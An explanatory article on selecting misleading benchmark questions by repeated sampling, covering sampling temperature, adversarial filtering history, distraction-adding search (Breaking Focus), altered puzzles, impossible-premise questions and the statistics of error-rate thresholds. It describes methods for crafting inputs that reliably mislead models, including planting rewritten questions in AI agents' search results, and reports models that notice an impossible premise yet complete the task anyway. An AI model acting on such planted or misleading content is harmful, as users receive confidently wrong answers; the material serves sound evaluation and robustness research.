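# Selecting misleading test questions by how often a model gets them wrong over repeated samples

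## What the method does and where it came from

Developers compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by testing them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One way to build a hard benchmark is to write or rewrite many candidate questions, ask a model each one several times, and keep those it usually gets wrong.

One example in *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the question "How does drinking coffee affect your growth?" The options are that coffee does not affect growth, that it stunts growth, and that it prevents you from growing taller. The recorded answer is that coffee has no effect. The altered version keeps the question but adds a sentence before it about studies that link heavy caffeine use in adolescence to weaker bones and perhaps to growth, and a sentence after it about teenage eating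 habits. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered the altered version with the option that coffee prevents you from growing taller.

Suppose a developer asks a model the altered question five times and gets "stunts growth" three times, "prevents you from growing taller" once and "no effect" once. Four of the five answers are wrong. A developer who keeps questions with at least four wrong answers would include this one in the test. Huang and colleagues kept a question only if all five answers were wrong, so they would have dropped it.

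### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next. The software turns those scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A different draw early in an answer can change the rest of it, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

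Sampling temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters into each draw. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a model has only two tokens to choose from, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, those probabilities become about 69% and 31% at 0.5 and about 98% and 2% at 0.1. Near zero, the model picks the first token almost every time. Above 1, the probabilities move closer to even.

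"Wrong five times out of five" is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature. Huang and colleagues generated their altered questions at a temperature of 0.7 but evaluated models at 0.001, where five answers to the same question are nearly identical. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and checked whether the most frequent answer was right. For every model, the more often an answer came up, the more likely it was to be correct. The method is meant to find questions that go against this pattern, where a model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

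### The procedure in order

Projects differ in the details, and few carry out every step, but the full procedure runs like this:

1. Collect *original questions*, meaning source questions with a known answer. The recorded answer is the *answer key*. In their first experiment Huang and colleagues took 100 originals from each of four existing benchmarks.

2. Make *rewritten questions* from the originals, usually with the help of a language model. An *answer-preserving rewrite* is meant to leave the correct answer alone, as in the coffee example. An *answer-changing rewrite* looks like the original but has a different correct answer. Put "According to the old saying" in front of the coffee question, for instance, and the correct option becomes "stunts growth". All the questions under consideration before any selection make up the *candidate pool*.

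3. Apply a *similarity filter*, a rule that keeps or drops a rewrite according to how close its text or meaning is to another question. Huang and colleagues had a language model judge whether the meaning had shifted, and they also discarded any rewrite more than ten times as long as its original. Similarity can serve the opposite purpose too. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, measured it in order to keep their generated questions varied.

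4. Put each surviving question several times to the *selection model*, the model whose wrong answers decide what stays. Several selection models together form a *panel*. The answers that come back are the *selection samples*.

5. Grade each answer against the key. Multiple choice makes this easy, while free-form answers often need a second language model as grader. The share of wrong answers is an estimate of the question's *error rate*, which is the probability that the model answers it wrongly.

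6. Apply the threshold, such as four wrong out of five, and drop everything below it.

7. Check that the remaining questions are valid. A *misleading question* is sound, has a correct key, and draws a model towards a particular wrong answer. A *broken question* has a wrong key, several defensible answers or missing information. Both kinds produce the same pile of wrong answers, so the threshold cannot separate them.

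8. Draw *fresh samples*, new answers made after the selection is over, and measure performance on those. Include some *held-out models*, which took no part in the selection.

The coffee question shows why step 7 takes some care. A strict reader could object that the added sentence about caffeine and bone density is evidence, and that it makes "no effect" less obviously the best option. If the sentence had reported that coffee makes teenagers shorter, many people would call the question broken.

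### Why not just use ordinary questions?

The main reason to select questions that models often get wrong is that a question no longer helps rank models once they all get it right. If every model gets the same 95 questions right out of 100, their ranking depends on the other five. Tests have been losing their usefulness this way for years. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recall in *Dynabench* that GLUE, a set of language tasks that its creators had thought beyond the methods of the day, was saturated within a year. According to *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), the usual remedy is still to release a harder test. One of its examples is MMLU-Pro, a successor to the general-knowledge test MMLU, with ten answer options instead of four and added questions that need more reasoning.

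Misleading questions are also rare, even when someone is trying to write them. When Huang and colleagues had a model add distracting context with a single prompt and no further selection, average accuracy across seven models fell from 84.3% on the original questions to 77.4%. It fell to 32.3% only after they searched through many versions of each question and kept the ones that worked. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), crowdworkers trying to fool a reading-comprehension model that is now several generations old succeeded 8.8% of the time on average.

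A random sample of questions not designed to mislead would presumably contain even fewer misleading ones. If one ordinary question in fifty misleads a model, a random test of 500 contains about ten such questions, too few to study. Collecting 200 requires a pool of about 10,000 and a way to pick them out. But the finished test no longer resembles the pool. Brown and colleagues concede that scores on questions made to be hard for a particular model are not easy to interpret.

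### History: from SWAG to SimpleQA

The idea of building test sets around models' mistakes is older than chatbots. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes two common approaches. Developers either filter the easy examples out of an existing set or have people write new examples while a model tries to answer them.

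The name "adversarial filtering" comes from *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a multiple-choice test in which a model reads a video caption and picks what happens next. The right ending comes from the real next caption, and the wrong ones come from a language model. In earlier datasets, people wrote the wrong answers, and small habits of style gave those answers away. So Zellers and colleagues generated 1,023 endings for each caption and used a group of simple classifiers to detect stylistic clues. In each round, they trained the classifiers on a random part of the data, tested them on the rest, and replaced endings that the classifiers easily rejected with harder ones. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowdworkers then checked the result, and endings they found too plausible were not used as wrong answers. The filter selected wrong answer options rather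 than whole questions, but it already chose them by whether models failed on them.

People scored 88% on SWAG and the best models at release scored below 60%, but BERT, a new language model from Google, soon passed 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that BERT lost only about 12 points when given the endings without the caption, which suggests that it was mostly recognising machine-written style. They reran the filter to select endings that BERT got wrong. BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75% with endings from SWAG's old text generator, however long the filter ran, but it dropped below 30% with endings from GPT, a better generator. A filter can only choose from the candidates it is given, so weak candidates limit how hard the test can get. On the finished HellaSwag, people scored 95.6% and the largest BERT 47.3%.

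The other approach replaces the generator with a person. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers a short passage and a target label, and asked them to write a statement that the passage supports, contradicts or leaves open, depending on the label. A model immediately predicted the label, and if it was correct, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people checked each statement the model got wrong, and a third settled disagreements. Confirmed model errors made up about 18% of the statements in the first round and between 8% and 9% in the next two, which used stronger models. The first-round model scored zero on that round's test set "by design", as Nie and colleagues put it, because the set contained only statements it had got wrong. Dynabench later turned this kind of collection into a public web platform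 with four language tasks. Kiela and colleagues observed that by then it was no longer so easy to write examples that a model gets wrong.

None of this involved asking one model the same question repeatedly. The most similar early method is probably AFLite, a filtering algorithm that Phang and colleagues adapted for test sets. It trains many weak classifiers on different random portions of the data, records the share of them that predict each example's label correctly, and removes the examples with a high share. That share is a rate over repeated attempts, but the variation comes from retraining rather than from randomly sampling answers from a single trained model.

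SimpleQA, the factual-question benchmark that Wei and colleagues released at OpenAI in 2024, selected questions using one answer from each of four models rather than repeated samples from a single model. Human trainers wrote a question, marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and could proceed with the question only if at least one answer was incorrect. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4 with different release dates. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier. Although the rule was lenient, the resulting 4,326 questions were still hard for models of the time, with GPT-4o getting 38.2% right.

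### Current practice: KMMMU

Selection by model failure remains common in 2026. *SLU-2K* (2026), a benchmark for sign language translation, keeps a question only if it is hard for a first model and then a second, and a model can answer it when given the reference sentence. *KMMMU* (2026), a test of questions with images from Korean civil-service, technical and olympiad exams, may be the most drastic recent example. Lee, Son and colleagues started with 68,214 questions, rewrote none of them, and passed them through four models in turn, removing those each model answered correctly.

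| Selection model | Questions in | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision-Instruct | 68,214 | 18,309 | 49,905 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 49,905 | 8,390 | 41,515 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 41,515 | 18,368 | 23,147 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 23,147 | 19,681 | 3,466 |

About 5% of the questions in the pool remained after filtering, and the last model removed 85% of the questions that reached it. Of the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) that Lee and colleagues tested, the best scored 42.05% on the remaining questions. They acknowledge that these are not a random sample of Korean exam questions.

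Other tests filter their questions less strictly. According to Lee and colleagues, MMLU-Pro removed questions that more than four of eight models solved, and MMMU-Pro, a test with images, removed those that at least three of four models could solve from the text alone. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of expert questions, tested its questions on leading models before experts reviewed them.

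KMMMU's rule differs from repeated sampling in that a single correct answer from any of the four models removes a question. A question that each model would get wrong 80% of the time is hard for all four, but its chance of passing every stage is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so it is more likely to be removed than kept. A developer who sampled each model repeatedly would get an estimate of that 80% and could decide whether it was high enough. Lee and colleagues ran each model three times on the finished test and reported the average score, but they did not use those runs to choose the questions.

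## How misleading rewrites are produced

Lee and colleagues did not rewrite their exam questions, so they needed a very large pool. A developer who rewrites questions can start with a few hundred and rewrite each one until a model fails. Published projects have done this in roughly three ways: adding distracting context, altering a familiar puzzle so that its answer changes, and building a question on an impossible premise.

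### Three kinds of rewrite

Some misleading rewrites add context around a question without changing the question itself. Huang and colleagues started with "What is made of minerals?", which had the options alcohol, electricity, car engines and Stonehenge. They added a sentence before it about complex machines that rely on minerals for their components, and a sentence after it about trace minerals in the products of fermentation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, picked Stonehenge without the added sentences and car engines with them. The first added sentence hints at car engines and the second at alcohol, which are both wrong, and neither sentence relates to Stonehenge.

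A changed puzzle looks almost the same as a famous one but has a different answer. In the famous version of one puzzle, three ants sit at the corners of a triangle, each picks a direction at random, and the reader must find the probability that any two collide. The ants avoid each other only if they all go the same way round, which happens in two of the eight equally likely combinations of directions, so the answer is 3/4. In the changed version, all three ants pick clockwise, so they never meet and the answer is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4.

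A question with an impossible premise also includes numbers that make it look like an ordinary calculation. In one example, a shopper has 320 game tokens from an amusement park, each with a face value of 10 yuan, and plans to use 28 of them to pay for 280 yuan of goods at a supermarket. The supermarket takes 30 yuan off purchases of 200 yuan or more. The task is to work out how much the shopper has to pay and how much change is due. The arithmetic is easy, but the premise is impossible because supermarkets don't accept game tokens.

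Added context is an answer-preserving rewrite, and a changed puzzle is an answer-changing one. The game-token question fits neither label very well because its developers started from an impossible situation, rather than an ordinary question with a known answer, and kept rewriting it to make the impossibility harder to spot.

### Familiar puzzles with new answers

For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 variants like the ant puzzle by hand, based on 25 well-known riddles and logic problems. Most of the originals came from Wikipedia, puzzle forums and brainteaser collections, and the researchers edited some others that ChatGPT had generated. For each original, they changed a constraint, a number or another detail so that the reasoning kept roughly the same structure but led to a different answer. When a model gave a valid answer they had not intended, they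 reworded the puzzle.

They also turned 43 of the more open-ended variants into closed questions. One variant describes a hot, rainy day on which a dog crosses a river without using the bridge and without getting a single fur wet, and asks how the dog did it. The closed version asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. (The dog is bald.)

The leading models were close to perfect on the original puzzles, but on the variants the best of them, OpenAI's o3, got 59.73% right, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.39% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.36%. GPT-4o, which unlike o3 does not write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, got 29.53%. The reasoning clearly helped, since o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. Size seems to have mattered less, as Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, got 49.7%.

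Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use "phantom recall" for answers in which a model confidently reproduces a memorised solution that no longer fits. Their clearest case is a riddle about a condemned man who must choose between a room of fire, a room of gunmen and a room of hungry lions. In the usual version the lions have not eaten for years, so they are dead and the room is safe, but the variant changes this to three days. GPT, Gemini and Claude models still sent the man to the lions and said the animals would be dead or too weak to hurt him. That reasoning presumably came from the original riddle.

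Some of the errors probably come from unclear puzzles, though. The recorded answer to the lion variant is the room with the fire, because the fire is in a fireplace, but the wording only barely supports that reading. The ant variant has the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which is unclear because a random pick needs more than one option. One of the three models' responses included the explicit assumption that the ants pick a direction at random, which makes 3/4 correct.

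Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not describe selecting variants because models fail on them. Models score lower on these variants than they would on ordinary puzzles, but the variants are not a set of known failures.

Writing variants by hand is slow, but language models can now do much of it. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to rewrite questions from existing benchmarks so that their answers changed. Each rewrite keeps the original's topic, event or type of answer but changes a constraint or what the question asks for. For example, a question about the official winner of the Best Picture award might become one about the film that the presenters announced first. GPT-5.4 then checked each rewrite, accepting it only if it was unambiguous and its new answer was correct for the rewritten question but wrong for the original. Because the same model wrote and checked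 the rewrites, it could miss its own factual errors.

Zhang and colleagues left the original question unchanged and inserted the rewritten question, with its correct answer, into the search results of AI agents working on the original. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 17.3 points, for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight search agent. The agents' wrong answers often matched the correct answer to the rewritten question, as did 27% of all final answers in the setting with the largest drop.

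### Impossible premises and tempting sums

The game-token question comes from SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 questions that Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. In the question behind the title, someone who lives 50 metres from a car wash asks whether to walk or drive there. Gemini and DeepSeek models recommended walking because the distance was short, even though that would leave the car at home. Wu and colleagues call this salience bias, in which explicit details such as "50 meters" outweigh an unstated requirement, such as having the car at the car wash.

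SaliTrap's questions have four kinds of impossible premise. The tool may be unsuitable (carrying sand in an open funnel), or the setting may stop it working (navigating by compass in an extremely strong magnetic field). Other questions describe something that time or biology makes impossible, such as studying the day after tomorrow to raise the score of an exam that is already over. The rest, like the one about game tokens, describe something that breaks an institution's rules.

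Unlike the puzzle variants, these questions went through repeated rounds of rewriting and testing against models:

1. Experts wrote a small set of starting examples. Each came with a statement of what is impossible about it, an explanation of the correct response and some distracting numbers. A language model then generated more examples of each kind.
2. Three automated checkers, also language models, examined each candidate. One confirmed that the impossible action was still impossible. Another considered the question with its numbers and procedures removed, and checked that the impossibility was still there and that no ordinary part of the task could be answered on its own. The last checker scored how natural the question sounded.
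3. One of four selection models answered the question, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the answer. The four, which took turns, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.7 itself.
4. If the answer was a failure and the question sounded natural, the question went through. If the answer was a failure but the question sounded artificial, a model rewrote it in more natural language. And if the question sounded natural but the selection model had spotted the problem, a model rewrote it to hide the problem better. Rewrites went back to step 2.
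5. Each candidate that got through faced five more rounds of answering and judging. Wu and colleagues kept it only if the most common verdict matched the original one, and they took at most five questions from each starting example.

The rewriting model was also told not to make a question harder by changing the physical facts, such as making the funnel hold sand, or by using phrases such as "assume this is possible" or "ignore reality". With those phrases, a model answering the question could reasonably treat it as hypothetical and just do the sums.

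Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on the finished questions. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the problem and declining the task in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, eight of the 12 models scored below 30%, and the weakest, MiniMax-M2.7, scored 8.8%. All 12 failed on 207 questions. The more distracting numbers a question contained, the worse the models did on average. The four selection models are among the 12, so these scores partly reflect how Wu and colleagues chose the questions. They describe SaliTrap as a way to expose weaknesses rather than to estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

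Many responses pointed out the problem and then completed the task anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, did this in 44.0% of its responses, while in 27.1% it identified the problem and declined. It therefore went ahead in about 62% of the cases where it recognised the problem early on. The same calculation gives about 20% for Claude Opus 4.7. Wu and colleagues report 86.2% for GLM-5.1, but they calculate it only from failed responses, which leaves out every case where the model recognised the problem and acted correctly.

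They argue that models have the common sense they need but do not apply it. Their evidence includes a follow-up test in which they removed the shopping or transport story and asked four models directly whether the impossible statement could be true. Each model gave a sound answer in more than 90% of cases. But the test covered only questions on which a model had already pointed out the problem before going ahead, so it is not surprising that the model knew about it. The test does not show whether models also knew about the problem when their responses never mentioned it.

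A different experiment gives better support. Wu and colleagues reran the whole benchmark with an instruction to check first whether the task was physically possible. Scores rose from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model. So the models could recognise many of the problems they had missed or ignored. Because every question in SaliTrap has an impossible premise, the experiment doesn't measure how often the same instruction would make a model reject a reasonable task.

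### Searching for the right distraction

Huang and colleagues' *Breaking Focus* is the most complete published example of rewriting a question until a model keeps getting it wrong. It adds distracting context to the question and treats the choice of context as a search problem. A "proxy model" writes the distractions, and a "victim model" (the selection model in the terminology above) answers the questions. The same model played both roles in all of Huang and colleagues' experiments.

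The search begins with a multiple-choice question and proceeds as follows:

1. For each wrong option, the proxy writes one sentence that makes the option seem more plausible. Its instructions are to hint at the option without naming it and without contradicting the correct answer. The coffee question has two wrong options, so it produces two rewrites.
2. The filters for length and meaning remove unsuitable rewrites.
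3. The victim answers each remaining rewrite five times. The share of correct answers is the success rate, $r$, so two correct answers out of five give $r = 0.4$.
4. If $r = 0$, the rewrite counts as successful. (The name is slightly confusing, because a successful rewrite is one on which the victim had no success.)
5. Any other rewrite joins a queue. The search takes the one with the highest value from the queue and returns to step 1, where the proxy adds another sentence to it.

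The value of a rewrite depends on its success rate and its depth, which is the number of rounds of distraction it has been through:

$$V = e^{\alpha/r} \times \text{depth}^{-\gamma}$$

Huang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2 and $\gamma$ to 1, so the value is $e^{2/r}$ divided by the depth. It rises as the success rate $r$ or the depth falls. The formula is undefined at $r = 0$, but those rewrites have already succeeded, so no value is needed.

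At depth 2, a rewrite with one correct answer out of five has a value of $e^{10}/2$, or about 11,013. A rewrite with two correct answers has a value of $e^{5}/2$, or about 74.

| Correct answers out of five | $r$ | Value at depth 1 | Value at depth 2 | Value at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 22,026 | 11,013 | 7,342 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 148 | 74 | 49 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 28.0 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 12.2 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
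| 5 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

The search almost always expands the rewrite that the victim answers worst. A rewrite with one correct answer would have to be about 148 rounds deep before it ranked below a first-round rewrite with two. Depth matters mainly among rewrites that the victim still answers well. For example, a rewrite with four correct answers at depth 2 ranks below one with five at depth 1. Because the formula is so steep, a single answer, which may have been right or wrong by luck, can also decide which rewrite the search expands next.

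On CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA, which test everyday knowledge and elementary science, at least 80% of the successful rewrites appeared within the first three rounds of the search. On MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, nearly 30% took five rounds or more. Even a short search can add a lot of text, and about 70% of the successful OpenbookQA rewrites were more than five times as long as the original questions.

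### How much harder the questions became

Huang and colleagues ran two main experiments. In the smaller one, five victim models each searched for distractions for 100 questions from each of four datasets: the three just mentioned and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The larger one used GPT-4o-mini as the only victim and 300 original questions from each dataset. They then gave the rewritten questions to seven models, most of which had not been the victim. The effect varied a lot. In the larger experiment, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 22.8% on OpenbookQA, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 84.0% to 73.4% on TruthfulQA.

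They also compared the search with three simpler rewriting methods. The first used a model to reword the question at ten times the length, the second used a single prompt to add distracting context, and the third was DyVal2, an earlier framework for generating new versions of test questions. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Original | Longer wording | One-prompt context | DyVal2 | Search |
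|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.0 | 72.7 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 86.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 65.0 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7 | 65.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.0 | 73.7 | 81.0 | 69.7 | 33.4 |
| o1-mini | 86.0 | 69.4 | 77.0 | 69.7 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 74.0 | 39.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9 | 83.8 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 49.5 |
| Average | 84.3 | 75.7 | 77.4 | 69.1 | 32.3 |

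The gap between the search and the simpler methods is huge, but the comparison is not quite fair. The simpler methods had no selection step, whereas the search kept only rewrites that a victim model had got wrong five times out of five. The added text may also have differed. One of Huang and colleagues' prompt templates forbids any reference to the answer options. If that template produced the one-prompt rewrites, as it seems to have, they contained general background, while the search used sentences that each hinted at a particular wrong answer. That would help explain why the one-prompt rewrites did slightly less damage than simply making the question longer.

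A fairer test of the search would compare it with a version that also generates targeted distractions and keeps the failures, but does not use the success rate to decide what to expand. Huang and colleagues ran a similar comparison as an ablation, which removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The full method found a successful rewrite for 59% of questions, compared with 57% without the depth term and 53% without the success-rate term.

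So the formula seems to contribute fairly little, and most of the effect comes from writing many targeted distractions and checking which ones work. Even with 300 questions in each condition, a gap of six percentage points between separate samples would be only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. The sampling temperature may also explain the small gap. If the search drew its five answers at the near-zero temperature that Huang and colleagues used for evaluation, $r$ would nearly always be 0 or 1, and the formula would have few intermediate values to use.

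Based on the ablation, someone building a test this way could probably find most of the same questions with a simple loop that writes distractions, samples answers and keeps the failures.

### Choosing which originals to rewrite

Some questions, such as simple arithmetic, are hard to make misleading by adding a few sentences. Huang and colleagues estimate that they used about 37% of their compute on such questions. To avoid this, they trained classifiers, small models that predict from the original question alone whether the search for a misleading rewrite is likely to succeed. The training labels came from GPT-4o-mini's results in the larger experiment.

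Without screening, the search could succeed on about 56% of the originals in the classifiers' test set, compared with about 81% of those the best classifier selected. The predictions also carried over to other victims. With GPT-4o as the victim, for instance, screening raised the success rate from 52.7% to 72.3%.

In a separate cost comparison, screening raised the success rate from 59% to 82% and lowered the cost of each successful question from 0.82 to 0.64 US cents. Even without screening, 175 successful questions cost only about $1.44 in total, so saving money is a weak reason to screen. Screening also makes the finished test even less like the pool it came from, because it removes the questions on which models are hardest to distract.

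### Warnings and training

Huang and colleagues tried telling models to focus only on relevant information and ignore distracting details. The instruction made almost no difference. The largest gain was 2.6 percentage points, for GPT-4o-mini, and two of the seven models did slightly worse.

Warnings helped more with the other kinds of rewrite. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five open-weight models not to rely on memorised solutions or unstated assumptions, accuracy on the changed puzzles rose by between 4.7 and 10.1 points. The instruction to check for physical impossibility added about 30 points on SaliTrap. This may be because a model can judge whether a task is possible, whereas telling it to ignore irrelevant details doesn't help if it has already taken the distraction to be relevant.

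Training worked much better than warnings on questions with added context. Huang and colleagues trained models on about 1,200 examples, each with a question, a correct answer and a wrong answer. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer of each pair. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on rewritten questions rose from 19.5% to 68.0%, ahead of GPT-4o without this training at 56.8%. Qwen2.5-7B went from 21.2% to 44.0% and Gemma-2-2B from 25.7% to 43.2%. No original question had rewrites in both the training set and the test set, so the models could not just memorise the answers.

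Huang and colleagues believe that training made the models better at ignoring irrelevant context. They point out that Phi-3.5-mini still got 82.1% of its earlier mistakes wrong after training, which suggests that it had not just learned new facts. But a model could get the same result by learning to avoid whatever option the added sentences hint at, because that option is always wrong in these questions. Such a model would do badly on ordinary questions where the context is useful.

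Testing on a different kind of distraction would help separate the two explanations. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that training on strong distractors also improved performance on problems unlike those in the training data. This makes the shortcut less likely to be the full explanation, although they used a different benchmark and different training data.

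### Newer models

All seven models in the main results of *Breaking Focus* date from 2024. A later version of the same work, *Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reports an average performance drop of over 45%. Models have improved a lot since then, and a sentence about caffeine may no longer distract a leading model.

Several papers from 2026 are relevant, though none repeats the search. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on logic problems with a growing number of irrelevant rules. Most remained stable with 32 extra rules, and several, including Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b, were still perfect with 128. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 65% with 64. Nobody had selected these rules for their ability to mislead models. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which studies how reasoning models cope with distracting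 context, uses distractions more like those of Huang and colleagues. Its prompt is for a long document that makes a problem harder without changing the answer, and the suggested material is near-miss reasoning and typical pitfalls.

SaliTrap is probably the best guide to what repeating Huang and colleagues' search would find. Its developers also rewrote questions until a model failed, and the newest models they tested came out in April 2026. Even the best of those models failed on 45% of the rewritten questions. A new search would therefore probably still find distractions that work on recent models, but the 2024 figures are a poor basis for predicting how many it would find or how long it would take.

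## What a few sampled answers reveal about the error rate

Huang and colleagues accepted a rewritten question once the model had answered it wrongly in all five samples. A model that gets a question wrong only half the time will still give five wrong answers in a row about once in 32 attempts, so a developer who tests thousands of rewrites will collect some that passed by luck. How many depends on the number of samples, the threshold and the mix of questions in the pool.

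### From wrong answers to an error rate

If $k$ out of $n$ answers are wrong, the natural estimate of the question's error rate is $k/n$. As long as the answers are independent, so that one has no effect on the next, the number of wrong answers follows a binomial distribution. Writing $e$ for the true error rate (not the constant 2.718 in the earlier formulas), the probability of exactly $k$ wrong answers is

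$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} e^k (1-e)^{n-k}$$

Selecting questions by repeated sampling works for any model, as *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because it needs only a right-or-wrong grade for each answer. If a question is kept only when all five sampled answers are wrong, a question with a true error rate of $e$ is kept with probability $e^5$. That is 3% at an error rate of 0.5, 33% at 0.8 and 59% at 0.9. The rule therefore rejects 97% of questions that the model gets right half the time, but also 41% of those it gets wrong nine times out of ten.

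A few samples give only a rough estimate of the error rate. At a true error rate of 0.5, the usual 95% margin of error is about 44 percentage points with five samples, 25 with 16 and 10 with 100. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* treats 100 samples per question as enough for a stable estimate.

The usual margin formula fails when every answer is wrong, because it gives a margin of zero. A better approach is to find the lowest error rate $e$ at which a run of $n$ wrong answers still has a 5% chance. Solving $e^n = 0.05$ gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of $0.05^{1/n}$.

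| Wrong answers in a row | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 0.91 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

Five wrong answers are still compatible with a model that gets the question right 45% of the time. No number of wrong answers proves that a model can never get a question right. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) makes this point about problems that a model never solves in testing, since the chance of success may be small but not zero.

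It is tempting to read the bound as meaning that 95% of the selected questions have an error rate above 0.55. That doesn't follow, because the proportion also depends on the pool. Suppose a pool of 10,000 questions contains mostly easy ones:

| True error rate | Questions in the pool | Expected to pass five out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9,000 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 59 |

About 90 questions pass, and a third of them have a true error rate of 50% or less. The model got every selection sample wrong, but the average true error rate of these questions is about 75%, so the measured error rate will fall on fresh samples.

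A developer can estimate the mix from the counts themselves. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, to the success rates of all the questions together. If the fitted curve for error rates has parameters $a$ and $b$, the best estimate for a single question becomes

$$\frac{a + k}{a + b + n}$$

The estimate depends heavily on how error rates are distributed across the pool. Take two pools that both have an average error rate of 20%. In one, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, many questions have middling error rates, and five wrong answers out of five give an estimate of 0.73. In the other, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$, most error rates are close to 0 or 1, and the same five answers give 0.93. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions* reports that success rates tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which helps when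 samples are few. But a search that keeps adding distractions to a question presumably produces many rewrites with error rates in between.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends comparing models with a similar calculation, putting an interval around each estimate and declaring no winner when the intervals overlap. The same caution applies to ranking questions by difficulty. If a model answers each question five times, a question it gets wrong all five times is not clearly harder than one it gets wrong four times.

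### What different thresholds let through

Requiring five wrong answers out of five is one possible rule. The table gives the chance that a question passes each of four rules, all using five samples.

| True error rate | All five wrong | At least four wrong | At least one wrong | One to four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 23% | 23% |
| 0.2 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 67% | 67% |
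| 0.5 | 3% | 19% | 97% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 74% | over 99% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 92% | over 99% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% | 5% |

Requiring at least one wrong answer removes little more than the questions the model almost always gets right. SimpleQA used this rule across four models, which suits a test meant to be challenging but not full of misleading questions.

Relaxing the rule from five wrong answers to four admits most of the questions with an error rate of 0.9 that the stricter rule rejects, but it also admits six times as many questions with an error rate of 0.5. In the example pool, about 320 questions would pass instead of 90, and the share with an error rate of 0.9 would fall from 66% to 29%.

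More samples help with both problems. If the developer keeps the 80% cut-off but draws 20 answers, so that a question needs at least 16 wrong answers to pass, 96% of the questions with an error rate of 0.9 pass and only 0.6% of those at 0.5 do. So if the budget allows, it is better to draw 20 answers and accept a few correct ones than to draw five and require all of them to be wrong.

A cut-off can also be stricter than it looks when there are few samples. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models on mathematics problems, draws four solutions per problem and typically keeps problems with a success rate below 25%. Four solutions can only give a success rate of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so this cut-off keeps a problem only if all four are wrong. A problem that the model fails 80% of the time has a 41% chance of being kept.

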